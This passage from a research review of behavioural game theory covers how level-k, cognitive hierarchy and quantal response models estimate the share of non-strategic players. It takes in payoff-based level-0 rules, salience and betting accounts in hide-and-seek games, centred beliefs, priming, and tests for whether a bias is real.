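| Level-2 with logit errors and a separate λ for the opponent | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with both λs varying by game | 96% |
| Mix of levels and both λs varying by game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

(All the models except Nash equilibrium also allow for risk aversion.)

In an earlier version of the study (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), the neural network's predictions typically missed the observed share by about 9 percentage points, and those of the best models with fixed parameters missed it by about 13. With about 39 choices per decision problem, sampling error alone can account for up to 8 points, so there may be little left for a better model to explain.

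They also tested QRE, which did about as well as the level-2 model. With risk aversion included, QRE scored 78% and level-2 scored 79% if players assumed that their opponents were as precise as themselves. Both rose to 86% if players could believe that their opponents' precision, λ, differed from their own. In these simple games, what players believed about others' errors mattered much more than whether they stopped at two steps of reasoning or reached an equilibrium.

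When the λs could vary by game, players' own λ averaged 9.3 and the λ they attributed to opponents averaged 1.1, so Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-2 players also seemed to expect far more errors than others made. But this model treats everyone as level-2, so the low λ for opponents may instead reflect a belief that some of them choose at random.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from letting noise vary with the game, and letting the mix of levels vary too added only one percentage point. Choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when players needed more steps of reasoning to reach an equilibrium, when payoffs varied more and when neither action was clearly better against a random opponent. They were also noisier when a player's highest possible payoff was further above the opponent's, which might reflect generosity as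 well as confusion. Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games with a higher index, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

Zhu and colleagues studied differences between games and did not try to estimate how people differ. Their level-2 model reaches 96% completeness with no non-strategic players, while the best of Wright and Leyton-Brown's original five models classifies about a third of players as level-0. An analyst therefore cannot infer the share of strategic players from predictive accuracy alone.

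If strategic players make more errors in complex games, a model with one λ for all games may wrongly count some of them as level-0. Collecting several choices from each person, in both simple and complex games, would help prevent this. Someone who responds to the opponent's incentives in simple games but chooses almost at random in complex ones is probably a strategic player who finds the complex games hard.

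## Describing players who do not reason about others

Any estimate of the level-0 share depends on what the analyst assumes level-0 players do. Most studies assume that they choose uniformly at random. In a level-k model, this assumption determines both how level-0 players choose and how level-1 players expect others to choose. Researchers disagree about whether anyone really plays the way level-0 players are assumed to.

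### Do level-0 players exist?

Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) argue in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that level-0 exists mainly in other players' minds, as a level-1 player's simple guess about the opponent. In the studies they survey, the estimated share of level-0 players is usually zero or small.

Crawford and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment that Costa-Gomes and Crawford published in 2006. Each of 88 people played 16 guessing games against one opponent at a time, without feedback. A player might have to guess between 300 and 500 with a target of 0.7, and would earn more the closer the guess was to 0.7 times the opponent's guess. Limits and targets changed from game to game, so each level predicts a distinctive series of 16 guesses. Forty-three people each matched a single type's predictions exactly in at least seven games, which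 hardly anyone could do by accident. Of these, 20 matched level-1, 12 level-2, 3 level-3 and 8 the equilibrium. For all but 10 of the 88, the best-fitting type explained the guesses significantly better than random choice did, so Crawford and colleagues put the level-0 share at 11% at most.

That limit applies only to people who choose uniformly at random. If someone always guessed near the middle of the allowed range without considering the opponent, one of the types could easily fit their guesses better than random choice does. A stricter check left 33 of the 88 people unclassified, mostly because their guesses had no discernible structure. Crawford and colleagues suggest treating such behaviour as error. If none of these 33 people were thinking about their opponents, the non-strategic share could be as high as 38%.

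Wright and Leyton-Brown treat level-0 players as a real part of the population. They fit a cognitive hierarchy model with logit errors to their ten pooled data sets and estimate that about a third of players are level-0. They present this as evidence against the view that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds.

Assuming that level-0 players choose uniformly at random can bias the estimated level-0 share in either direction. Under this assumption, any regular pattern in a person's choices is evidence that the person is not level-0, so the model classifies people who follow simple non-strategic rules as level-1 or level-2, which makes the estimate too low. But a model without trembles attributes strategic players' payoff-reducing mistakes to level-0, which makes the estimate too high.

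The two sides also measure different things. Costa-Gomes and Crawford classified people, using 16 choices from each. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled the choices without tracking who made them, so their level-0 share is a share of choices, not of people. Their model would fit equally well if everyone reasoned about the opponent in two thirds of the games and chose at random in the rest.

### Rules computed from the payoff table

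Even a player who never thinks about the opponent is unlikely to choose an action that always pays everyone very little. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, therefore replaced uniform choice with a mixture of simple rules. They considered six:

- Best case: choose the action with the highest possible payoff.
- Worst case: choose the action with the highest guaranteed payoff.
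- Regret: choose the action that can fall least far short of the best reply.
- Fairness: choose an action that can lead to the smallest gap between the players' payoffs.
- Total payoff: choose an action that can lead to the highest combined payoff.
- Symmetry: if the game is the same for both players, choose the action that pays most when both choose it.

All six rules are non-strategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition. Each rule reduces the payoffs in a cell to a single number, such as the player's own payoff or the sum of both players' payoffs, so a player who follows it cannot work out what the opponent would want to do.

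The level-0 player's choice probabilities come from a weighted sum of the rules:

P(a) = (w₀ + Σ wᵣfᵣ(a)) / Σ (w₀ + Σ wᵣfᵣ(b))

Here fᵣ(a) is 1 if rule r recommends action a and 0 otherwise, wᵣ is the rule's weight, and w₀ is a weight for random choice. The outer sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. If a rule recommends several actions, the 1 is divided equally among them. If it recommends all of them, the model omits the rule.

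Suppose the weights are 0.45 for random choice, 0.30 for fairness, 0.15 for the best case, and 0.05 each for the worst case and symmetry. In the game below, the player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right | Rule that recommends it | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 90, 20 | 10, 60 | Best case | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 | 32% |
| Middle | 50, 80 | 40, 10 | Worst case | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 27% |
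| Bottom | 30, 30 | 20, 70 | Fairness | 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 | 41% |

The level-0 player's most likely choice is Bottom, which pays less than Middle whatever the opponent does. A player who cares only about money would choose it only by mistake. Top and Middle are less informative, because a level-1 player also chooses Top, and a level-2 player, who expects Right, also chooses Middle.

The weight for random choice matters more than it seems, because the formula adds it to every action. In this example, it accounts for 1.35 of the total score of 1.85, so 73% of the level-0 player's choices are still random.

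Wright and Leyton-Brown tried every combination of the six rules in the cognitive hierarchy with logit errors and tested each on games they had held back. The best combination had four rules: best case, worst case, fairness and symmetry. Adding regret or total payoff improved the fit to the estimation data but worsened predictions for the held-back games, a sign of overfitting. Among the four rules, fairness had by far the largest weight, followed by the best case. Random choice still had nearly half of the total weight.

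The fairness and symmetry rules never both distinguish between actions in the same game. In a symmetric game, both players receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action, so every action can lead to a payoff gap of zero and the fairness rule recommends all of them. The symmetry rule applies only to symmetric games. Of the 142 games, 91 were symmetric, so the large weight on fairness comes entirely from the other 51.

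The four rules improved the predictions significantly, but the gain per choice was small. The probabilities that the original model and all the combinations gave to the choices in the held-back games differ by at most a factor of 10^14. With about 1,400 choices in each test, the new rules raised the probability of a typical choice by at most 2.4%. Level-k with trembles and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy improved more, and came much closer to the model with logit errors. One likely reason is that their strategic players' errors don't depend on payoffs, and payoff-based level-0 players partly make up for this.

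### What happens to the level-0 share

Wright and Leyton-Brown also tried a graded version of the four rules, in which an action scores higher the better it does on the rule's criterion, even if it is not the best. An action with a highest possible payoff of 85 is then almost as attractive as one with 90. Using the simple and graded rules together improved the predictions again. The median estimate of the level-0 share changed as follows:

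| Level-0 rule | Level-0 share, Poisson levels | Level-0 share, estimated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32% | 37% |
| Four simple rules | 37% | 37% |
| Simple and graded rules | 58% | 65% |

The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), which gave the level-0 share its own parameter instead of tying it to the average level. In that version, the four simple rules did not change the share, so the rise from 32% to 37% in the later version may result from the Poisson assumption. The share jumps with graded rules in both versions.

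A model with uniform level-0 players would probably classify some of the 58% as level-1, so the estimate does not show that most players are non-strategic. The graded rules with the largest weights are the best case and the worst case, and their weights are similar. In the example above, adding the best and worst payoffs gives 100 for Top, 90 for Middle and 50 for Bottom. These sums are exactly twice the payoffs that a level-1 player expects, because with two columns the average payoff is half the sum of the best and the worst. The match is looser in games with more columns and in Wright and Leyton-Brown's model, which rescales the scores before adding them. Even so, a level-0 player who follows the graded rules will often behave like a level-1 player who makes errors.

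The dispute over whether level-0 players exist is therefore partly about whether level-1 choices rest on a belief or on a habit.

### Adding non-strategic players to QRE

QRE assumes that everyone is strategic. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, relaxed this assumption. In their version, a fraction β of players follow a level-0 rule, and the others make quantal responses to correct beliefs about everyone, including the level-0 players:

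P(a) = βf(a) + (1 − β)Q(a)

Here f(a) is the probability that a level-0 player chooses action a, and Q(a) is the logit probability for a strategic player.

The researchers wanted to estimate what players value, much as economists infer from bids how much an item is worth to a bidder. To test such estimates, they needed data with a known right answer. They had 185 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play 24 games with three actions each. The players saw only their payoffs, which were random numbers up to 100. Afterwards, the researchers split every payoff into units of an imaginary good and an amount of money. If a unit is worth 10, for example, a payoff of 60 could be split into 4 units and 20 in money. The estimation procedure then had to recover the value of 10 from people's choices. If a unit were worth 5, the same 4 units and 20 in money would be worth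 only 40, so the model would predict different choices. The researchers repeated this for five values between 5 and 80, with 25 random splits for each.

The level-0 rule combined the best case, the worst case, fairness, total payoff and random choice. Each payoff-based rule used a logit formula, so an action slightly worse than the best on the rule's criterion was almost as likely to be chosen. The logit formula was essential because, with rules that select only the best action, the likelihood jumps as the value changes, and the search program never came within 10% of the true value.

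The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, and how often the estimate was within 10% of it across all five values:

| Strategic players | Level-0 players | Error, value 5 | Error, value 20 | Error, value 80 | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 1,041% | 64% | 20% | 12% |
| QRE | None | 14% | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| QRE | Uniform | 827% | 37% | 10% | 33% |
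| QRE | Payoff-based | 8% | 6% | 7% | 70% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors | Uniform | 193% | 12% | 8% | 52% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors | Payoff-based | 6% | 5% | 5% | 84% |
| None | Payoff-based | 13% | 12% | 12% | 45% |

Adding payoff-based level-0 players to QRE cut its error by about a third to a half, although at a value of 80 the difference was within the margin of error. Adding uniform level-0 players made QRE much worse when the value was low, so including the wrong kind of non-strategic player can be worse than including none. Chui (2023) notes in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* that the uniform assumption discards whatever non-strategic players' choices reveal about their preferences.

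The model is much less reliable for estimating how many players are strategic. In a larger sample of 364 people, the average estimate of β, the share of strategic players, ranged from 42% to 58% depending on which value the researchers used to split the payoffs, even though the choices and payoffs were the same each time. In another set of games, chosen so that successive levels would behave differently, β was between 67% and 79%. The method of estimation mattered even more. When Chui and colleagues used observed frequencies as players' beliefs, β was between 45% and 55%. When they computed the equilibrium instead, it was between 80% and 88%. Both methods gave average value estimates within 3% of the truth, so accurate estimates of what players want do not imply an accurate estimate of the strategic share.

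### What players write to their teammates

Choices alone cannot show how level-0 players behave, because the analyst must assume how they behave in order to identify them. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, devised the team-message method to avoid this problem and first used it in the guessing contest. A player who writes to a teammate that most people will say 50, so the team should say 33, believes that level-0 players choose 50 and has taken one step of reasoning beyond them. A player whose only reason for choosing 70 is liking the number is level-0.

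Wang and colleagues repeated the contest more than a decade later with the same procedure:

| | Burchardi and Penczynski | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People whose messages were level-0 | 17 (about a fifth) | 11 (15%) |
| Average number they proposed | 62.4 | 49.8 |
| Average belief about level-0 players | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |

In both experiments, higher-level players' beliefs about how level-0 players would play did not differ significantly from how they actually played. But there were so few level-0 players that the tests could have missed a fairly large difference. Burchardi and Penczynski reported that beliefs did not differ significantly from 50, but Wang and colleagues tested the average belief in each data set and found it significantly above 50 in both.

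It is also unclear whether level-0 players choose uniformly. Uniform choice is rejected in Burchardi and Penczynski's data but not in Wang and colleagues' data. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite a third experiment, by Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman, who used a random time limit to make people choose a number quickly before reconsidering. The first choices, which they treated as level-0, did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution.

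Burchardi and Penczynski estimated the non-strategic share at around one third with their statistical model, well above the one fifth they identified from messages. An earlier version of the model gave estimates of 22% to 37%. Crawford and colleagues criticised that version because it allowed level-0 players to make errors but required everyone else to best respond exactly, as the Poisson cognitive hierarchy does.

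Wang and colleagues also used the method in the extreme version of the 11–20 game, in which the box just left of 20 contains 11 and the box containing 19 is furthest from 20. Higher-level players placed 70% of the weight in their beliefs on level-0 players requesting 20, but only 12 of the 31 level-0 players (39%) proposed it. Another eight proposed 19, and the rest proposed amounts from 12 to 18. The difference between beliefs and behaviour was statistically significant, though only 21 people stated a belief that the research assistants could record.

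The popular request for 19 is a level-9 choice only if level-0 players always request 20. But 19 is the best response to what the level-0 players in this experiment proposed, so it could be a level-1 choice, and 20 could then be a level-2 choice. About a quarter of the level-0 players also proposed 19 themselves in their messages, so some of these requests may simply come from level-0 players, which is a simpler explanation than noisy introspection.

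The level-0 share also varied widely across the six games in the experiment, even though the same 72 people played all of them:

| Game | People who were clearly level-0 |
|---|---|
| Guessing contest, two thirds of the average | 15% |
| Guessing contest, one third of the average | 4% |
| Guessing contest, half of the average | 11% |
| 11–20 game, extreme order | 43% |
| 11–20 game, moderate order | 26% |
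| 11–20 game, usual order | 18% |

Practice may explain part of this, because everyone played the two-thirds contest before the other contests and the extreme version before the other 11–20 games. The 43% may also include some strategic players. Of the 47 people who proposed 19 or 20 in the extreme version, 34 mentioned securing a safe payoff. A player could choose 20 after deciding that the opponent was too hard to predict, but write only that 20 is safe. Still, an analyst should not assume that a person who is level-0 in one game will be level-0 in another.

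### Choosing a level-0 rule

Before looking at the data, the analyst should write down what a person who ignored the opponent would plausibly do in the game. If the game is shown as a payoff table, that person might choose by some mixture of best-case payoff, worst-case payoff and fairness. In the usual 11–20 game, they would probably request 20, since higher-level players placed 90% of their belief weight on that choice. Payoff-based rules help little when the actions differ only in their labels.

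It is best to fit at least two rules for level-0 play, including uniform choice, and report the level-0 share under each. If the rules predict held-back games about equally well but give very different shares, the data cannot show which share is right. The analyst should also include errors by strategic players, so that the model does not attribute every error to level-0 players. If the data allow it, the model should let level-1 players' beliefs about level-0 players differ from how level-0 players behave, since the two differed in the extreme 11–20 game.

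A quick way to check the uniform rule is to look at how often players choose an action that almost nobody would want. If a share s of players choose uniformly among m actions, each action should receive at least s/m of the choices. In the betting game that Rogers and colleagues studied, players who knew they could only lose by accepting did so 5.5% of the time. With two options, at most about 11% of these players were choosing uniformly, apart from sampling error. An estimate of 30% uniform level-0 players in data like these would be a clear sign that the rule is wrong.

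A payoff-based level-0 rule can also fail. If most of its weight goes to random choice, its other components describe little of what level-0 players do. If the estimated share of level-1 players falls sharply when the analyst adds graded rules, the level-0 rule probably now covers behaviour previously classified as level-1. The analyst can check this by finding games in which the level-0 rule and level-1 favour different actions and seeing which actions the reclassified people chose.

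## Biases that make choices look random: salience, central numbers and priming

Noise shifts choices in no particular direction, so it averages out over many choices, while a bias shifts them one way and remains in the average. Suppose many people estimate the average number their opponents will choose, and the true average is 30. If their errors are only noise, the mean estimate gets closer to 30 as more people take part. If a bias also raises every estimate by 10, the mean approaches 40 instead.

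Trembles and logit errors favour an option only because of its payoff. When an analyst fits them to biased players, the bias usually appears as lower estimated precision or a larger estimated share of level-0 players, even if the players thought hard about their opponents.

### How noise can pull estimates to the middle

Noisy perception can itself produce a bias. Suppose a player has a rough impression, s, of the opponents' average number, and a prior expectation, m, based on experience. If both the noise in the impression and the spread of true averages around m follow normal distributions, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average:

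estimate = w × s + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages around m. On a scale from 0 to 100, m might be 50. If σ and τ are both 20, w is one half. When the true average is 30, the player's impressions average 30 but the estimates average 40. In the contest to guess two thirds of the average, this player would choose about 27 instead of 20. If σ rises to 40, w falls to 0.2 and the estimates average 46, so noisier perception moves the estimates closer to m.

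Some people expect central values even when they know that all values are equally likely. *Heuristic centred-belief players* (Wolff, 2025) describes an experiment by Paolo Crosetto and colleagues in which people bid against a computer that they knew was equally likely to make any bid. When asked how likely the computer's bid was to fall into each of five equal ranges, most people still stated beliefs that peaked away from the ends of the scale.

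### Four boxes in a row

The best-known evidence of bias in games comes from hide-and-seek experiments that Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller published in 1996. One player hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. The other player opened one box and won the prize if it was inside.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each box 25% of the time. QRE predicts the same at every λ. So does a level-k model with uniform level-0 players, because someone who expects a random opponent has no reason to prefer any box. All these models predict the same choices as random play, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate the share of strategic players from this game.

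People's choices were far from uniform, as Crawford and Iriberri (2007) report in *Fatal Attraction*:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders (53) | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers (62) | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

With these frequencies, seekers find the prize 32% of the time instead of 25%. Hiders could have done much better by choosing the last box, which seekers opened only 11% of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that players naively avoided the ends of the row, and that hiders either did not expect seekers to do the same or did not see why it mattered.

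In another version, the hidden object was a mine that the seeker wanted to avoid. This swapped the two players' payoffs, and their choices roughly swapped too. The seekers' advantage in the original version therefore probably came from the payoffs rather than the order of moves.

### Salience as the starting point for reasoning

Crawford and Iriberri thought a lack of strategic thinking was unlikely to produce such a regular pattern in such a simple game. They proposed a level-k model in which level-0 players favour salient boxes. B stands out because of its label, and the two end boxes stand out because of their position. The third box, the central A, is the least salient.

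In the version that fits best, level-0 players favour the ends most. A level-1 hider avoids them by choosing the central A, while a level-1 seeker looks at the ends. A level-2 seeker expects a level-1 hider and so opens the central A. A level-2 hider expects a seeker at the ends and picks B or the central A. The higher levels follow in the same way, and players choose at random among equally good boxes:

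| Level | Estimated share | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Central A | Either end |
| 2 | 32% | B or central A | Central A |
| 3 | 24% | Either end or B | B or central A |
| 4 | 25% | Either end | Either end or B |

These shares imply that 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers choose the central A. The observed figures were 37% and 46% in the combined data from six versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers. (Some versions had boxes numbered 1 to 4. Crawford and Iriberri treated box 2 as equivalent to B and box 3 as equivalent to the central A.)

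Other models fitted slightly better. One was a level-k model in which level-0 players avoid salient boxes. Another was an equilibrium model in which seekers like salient boxes and hiders dislike them, but it fitted that well only if hiders' feelings were nearly twice as strong as seekers', and there was no obvious reason why they would be. Crawford and Iriberri preferred their own model because its assumptions were the same for both roles and it adapted better to other games. For example, it predicted people's first choices better than the alternatives in a card game with the options ace, 2, 3 and joker.

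The estimated level-0 share is zero if level-0 players must behave the same way as hiders and as seekers, but 100% if their behaviour may differ between the roles. With that freedom, the model can reproduce the data almost perfectly by copying each role's frequencies. Crawford and Iriberri ruled out the 100% estimate by fixing the share at zero, so their good fit is not evidence that everyone was strategic.

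### Does the same level-0 work in other games?

In *How Portable is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014), Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden tested the model on a wider range of games. The same people played hide-and-seek, coordination games (both players win if they choose the same option) and discoordination games (both win if they choose different ones). Each set of labels contained one odd option and was used in all three games.

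They argued that a level-0 player who ignores strategy should choose the same way in all three games. In the coordination games, most people chose the odd option, so in a level-k model it must also be the level-0 player's favourite. The model then predicts that the odd option will be unusually popular on average among hiders, seekers and discoordinators. In fact, the odd option was usually less popular than any model of this kind allows. They also noted that some plausible form of the model could explain seven of the 18 possible patterns of hide-and-seek choices, so its success with one of them was not surprising.

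Crawford (2018) replied in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* that even a naive player can tell coordination from hide-and-seek. In coordination games, people often look for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it, such as "choose the odd one". This process, called team reasoning, differs from level-k thinking. Crawford also argued that only models with successive best responses explain why seekers choose the central A more often than hiders do. In the new data, seekers still did so, but hiders now chose the ends somewhat more often than the central A.

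Crawford's objection to the coordination games is reasonable, but if level-0 behavior can change from game to game, the model predicts little until someone specifies how it changes. An independent measure of salience would help with that.

### Measuring salience

Wolff, in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured the salience of the four boxes in six ways. Three of them involved no game:

| Measure | A | B | A | A |
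|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 405 people who clicked on the box when asked to pick one | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |
| Average guess by 72 others about those clicks | 21% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
| Average rating by 90 people of how conspicuous the box was (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

B was the most salient box on every measure. The central A was never clearly the least salient, as Crawford and Iriberri's explanation requires.

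When Wolff fitted the model to the same hide-and-seek data with measured salience as level-0, it improved on random choice by at most a third as much as the original model. In the best-fitting version, the estimated level-0 share rose from zero to 38%. Wolff then assumed that players choosing among equally good boxes favour the more salient ones, and that higher-level players anticipate this. The model recovered more than 90% of the original improvement, and the level-0 share fell back to zero. Changing the tie-breaking rule therefore raised the estimated share of strategic players from 62% to 100%.

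Neither version fit the results of a discoordination game with the same labels. In that game, 40% of 72 people chose the central A and 26% chose B, but the revised model predicted 28% and 44%. Basing each person's level-0 on that person's own estimates of salience did not help much. The model still predicted that B would be the most popular box, and it fit too poorly for its estimate that 91% of people were level-0 to be credible.

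### Choosing as if betting on a lottery

Wolff, in *The Lottery Player's Fallacy*, suggests a simpler explanation. The study asked 140 people to bet on one of four boxes. The roll of a die then selected a box, and people received €12 if it was theirs and €4 otherwise. They had no opponent to think about, yet their bets on the boxes marked A, B, A and A resembled most of the choices people made in games:

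| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a random draw | 13% | 33% | 41% | 13% |
| Hiders | 15% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Seekers | 9% | 21% | 53% | 17% |
| Discoordination game | 18% | 21% | 38% | 24% |
| Coordination game | 14% | 72% | 13% | 1% |

Wolff compared bets and hide-and-seek choices for eight sets of labels. In seven, the most popular bet was also the most popular choice among both hiders and seekers. In the eighth, two boxes tied for the most bets.

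On this account, players think about the game until they conclude that no box is better than another. They then pick one as they would in a lottery, and forget that their opponent may be drawn to the same box. If hiders and seekers both chose each box as often as people bet on it, seekers would win 31% of the time. The coordination game is different because players can see a good reason to choose B.

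A mixture of betting-like choice and uniform choice also predicted new games better than any of the alternatives. Wolff fitted each model to two of three games and then predicted the third. The games were hide-and-seek, discoordination and one in which a player won by choosing the box immediately to the right of the opponent's. The betting mixture typically missed the observed frequencies by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for uniform choice and 18 for the level-k model with measured salience. Adding players who best respond to the bettors made the predictions worse. The mixture's advantage over uniform choice is small, so the evidence against the level-k models is stronger than the evidence for the betting account.

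The betting account also predicts the same choices for hiders and seekers, but 53% of seekers chose the central A and only 33% of hiders did. With 281 seekers and 339 hiders, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some hiders realized that the central A was risky and avoided it.

Someone who chooses this way may or may not be strategic. The third box is a best response for a player who believes that the opponent is equally likely to choose any box, but a player who likes that box and never considers the opponent would choose it too. An analyst who has only hide-and-seek choices cannot distinguish these two players under any error model.

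### Claiming 27, 30 or 33

In hide-and-seek, a bias drew players towards a central option. In another game, two players each claim €27, €30 or €33, and each receives the amount they claimed if the other claimed a different amount, and nothing otherwise. Wolff (2025) found that some players of this game avoided the central option because they expected others to choose it.

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, all three claims have the same expected payoff, v. If the opponent claims 27 with probability p₂₇, a claim of 27 is worth 27(1 − p₂₇), so

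27(1 − p₂₇) = 30(1 − p₃₀) = 33(1 − p₃₃) = v

Each probability is therefore 1 minus v divided by the claim. The three probabilities add up to 1, which gives v(1/27 + 1/30 + 1/33) = 2 and v ≈ 19.87. The probabilities are 26%, 34% and 40%. (There are also equilibria in which the two players behave differently, for example when one claims 30 and the other 33. Strangers have no way of agreeing who takes the larger amount.)

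The 168 people who played this game chose quite differently:

| Claim | Equilibrium | Observed | Expected payoff given the observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 26% | 31% | €18.6 |
| 30 | 34% | 21% | €23.7 |
| 33 | 40% | 48% | €17.2 |

The middle claim was worth the most but was chosen least often. This violates monotonicity, so no regular QRE can fit this result. According to Wolff, the usual QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy models all predict that larger claims are more common. Noisy introspection can sometimes produce a dip in the middle.

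Wolff ran 18 versions with different amounts, payment rules, numbers of options and groups of participants. In all of them, people chose the second-highest amount less often than in equilibrium. In 13, they chose the highest amount most often but the second-highest less often than the third-highest. Noisy introspection predicted a dip in only five of the 14 versions that had one.

An earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023), includes a survey of 80 experimental economists. Only 16 predicted this result, a dip in the middle, while 32 predicted the middle claim would be the most popular.

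### Players who expect others to choose the middle

To find out why people avoided the middle, Wolff asked 58 of the 168 participants what they thought others had chosen, and grouped similar answers. About half the answers resembled the beliefs of players in a noisy introspection model. Another 13 of the 58 (22%) had what Wolff calls a centred belief. On average, they expected 22% of the others to claim 27, 52% to claim 30 and 26% to claim 33.

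With this belief, the expected payoff is €24.4 for a claim of 33, €21.1 for a claim of 27 and €14.4 for a claim of 30. Seven of the 13 claimed 33, five claimed 27 and one claimed 30. Without these 13 people, the dip in the middle disappears from this sample. More of them chose the claims with higher expected payoffs, so their choices look like quantal responses to a wrong belief. These players are strategic by the definition used here, but a model that assumes correct beliefs would treat their choices as errors.

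Wolff calls the type "heuristic" because in two of three experiments these players best responded to their stated beliefs less often than others did. Some may have been trying to play safe. In a team version, the possible claims were 40, 44 and 48. Of those who proposed 40, 41% mentioned safety in their message, compared with 4% of the others. But claiming 40 is safe only if hardly anyone else does, and 29% of people proposed it.

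The clearest evidence for a less rational response comes from the 11–20 game, in which a player gets a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. Wolff reanalysed Goeree and colleagues' data from the version with the amounts in their usual order and found that 11 of 72 people had centred beliefs, which peaked at 17. Seven of the 11 requested less than 17, compared with 8% of the others. The 11 people made up 15% of the group but made 58% of the requests below 17.

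Given these players' average belief, the best request was 17, worth 20.8. Four of them requested 15, which was worth only 18.9. The other three low requests were for 16, which was worth about 20.4, so they were barely mistakes. The evidence that these players do not make quantal responses in this game therefore comes mainly from the four who requested 15.

Wolff then tested whether centred beliefs in one game predict choices in another. Ninety-eight people first chose among 17, 20 and 23 under the same rules as before, stated their beliefs and then played the 11–20 game. The 25 people with centred beliefs in the first game were about three times as likely as the others to request less than 17 in the second (28% against 9.6%). This is better evidence than the original grouping because Wolff had set out to test this prediction, but the sample is small, with seven low requests in each group.

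### Priming

A prime is a cue that brings an idea to mind before people choose. It can shift choices in a whole session without changing any payoffs, and an analyst who doesn't know about it may mistake the shift for a difference in reasoning.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *Gender differences and stereotypes in strategic thinking*, studied gender in the contest to guess two thirds of the average. Their first study used no prime. It covered 792 economics students at the University of Edinburgh, in six yearly groups. In three of the groups, the winner received £10, and in the others nothing. The average choices were:

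| | No prize | £10 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Women | 41.9 | 36.4 |

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages treat lower numbers as a sign of deeper reasoning. They conclude that women reasoned less deeply than men when there was no prize, and that the prize removed the difference. The evidence for this is weak, because chance could easily explain the result. The women's average fell by 3.6 points more than the men's, but the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 3.4 for that difference.

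In their second study, a laboratory experiment, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages varied whether they drew participants' attention to gender and whether groups were mixed. When they made gender salient, women showed deeper reasoning than men. The effect came from women who believed that women were better at the game. However, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages asked about this belief after the game, so playing may have influenced the answers.

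Similar priming effects have often failed to replicate. In 2018, Paulette Flore, Joris Mulder and Jelte Wicherts tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students and found that a reminder of gender stereotypes did not lower girls' scores in a mathematics test. In the same year, 23 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which thinking about professors had improved people's scores in a general-knowledge quiz, and found no effect among more than 4,000 participants. Neither project involved a game, so they don't show that the result for the guessing contest is wrong. But a surprising effect that depends on a subgroup's beliefs needs a large replication, with the analysis fixed in advance, before an analyst adjusts the estimated share of strategic players for it.

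Even if the effect is real, the prime may have led women to expect the other players to choose lower numbers. They would then choose lower numbers themselves without any extra steps of reasoning.

### Checking that a bias is real

After seeing a surprising pattern, an analyst can nearly always find a bias that fits it. A real bias should also correctly predict choices when something in the experiment changes.

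One test is to reorder the options. When Rubinstein and Tversky marked the boxes A, A, B and A, the second box was the most popular instead of the third, with 35% of hiders and 51% of seekers choosing it, so people were not simply drawn to the third position. Similarly, centred beliefs appeared in the 11–20 game when the amounts were in their natural order, but not when Goeree and colleagues scrambled them. Wolff suggests that people expect a bell-shaped distribution only when options have a natural order.

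Replacing a distinctive name or number with a neutral one can show whether it caused people's choices. When boxes were numbered 1 to 4, so that no label stood out, 36% of hiders and 48% of seekers still chose box 3, so position seems to matter by itself. In the claiming game, people might have avoided the middle amount, 30, because it is a round number. Wolff changed the amounts to 24, 27 and 30, and still only 15% chose the middle one, so roundness was not the reason.

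Removing the opponent shows how much of a pattern is not strategic. The bets on four boxes suggest that much of the preference for the central A does not depend on having an opponent. Wolff had people bet on a random draw from 27, 30 and 33, and 38% chose 30, nearly twice the share who claimed it in the game. The avoidance of 30 therefore seems to depend on having an opponent, which is consistent with some players expecting others to choose it.

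The most demanding test is to predict the same person's choices in a second game. The analyst classifies people using the first game, then writes down what each type should do in the second before looking at the choices made in it. If the types don't differ in the second game, the bias may have been a chance pattern or may be specific to the first game. Either way, the analyst should not use it to reclassify players in other games.

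In a new experiment, the analyst can also show each participant the options in a random order. A bias towards a position then averages out across the group, so it no longer makes one action look more popular than another. The bias still affects individual choices, and in a model that leaves out position, that effect will be counted as noise. The analyst should therefore record where each option appeared and estimate the effect of position.

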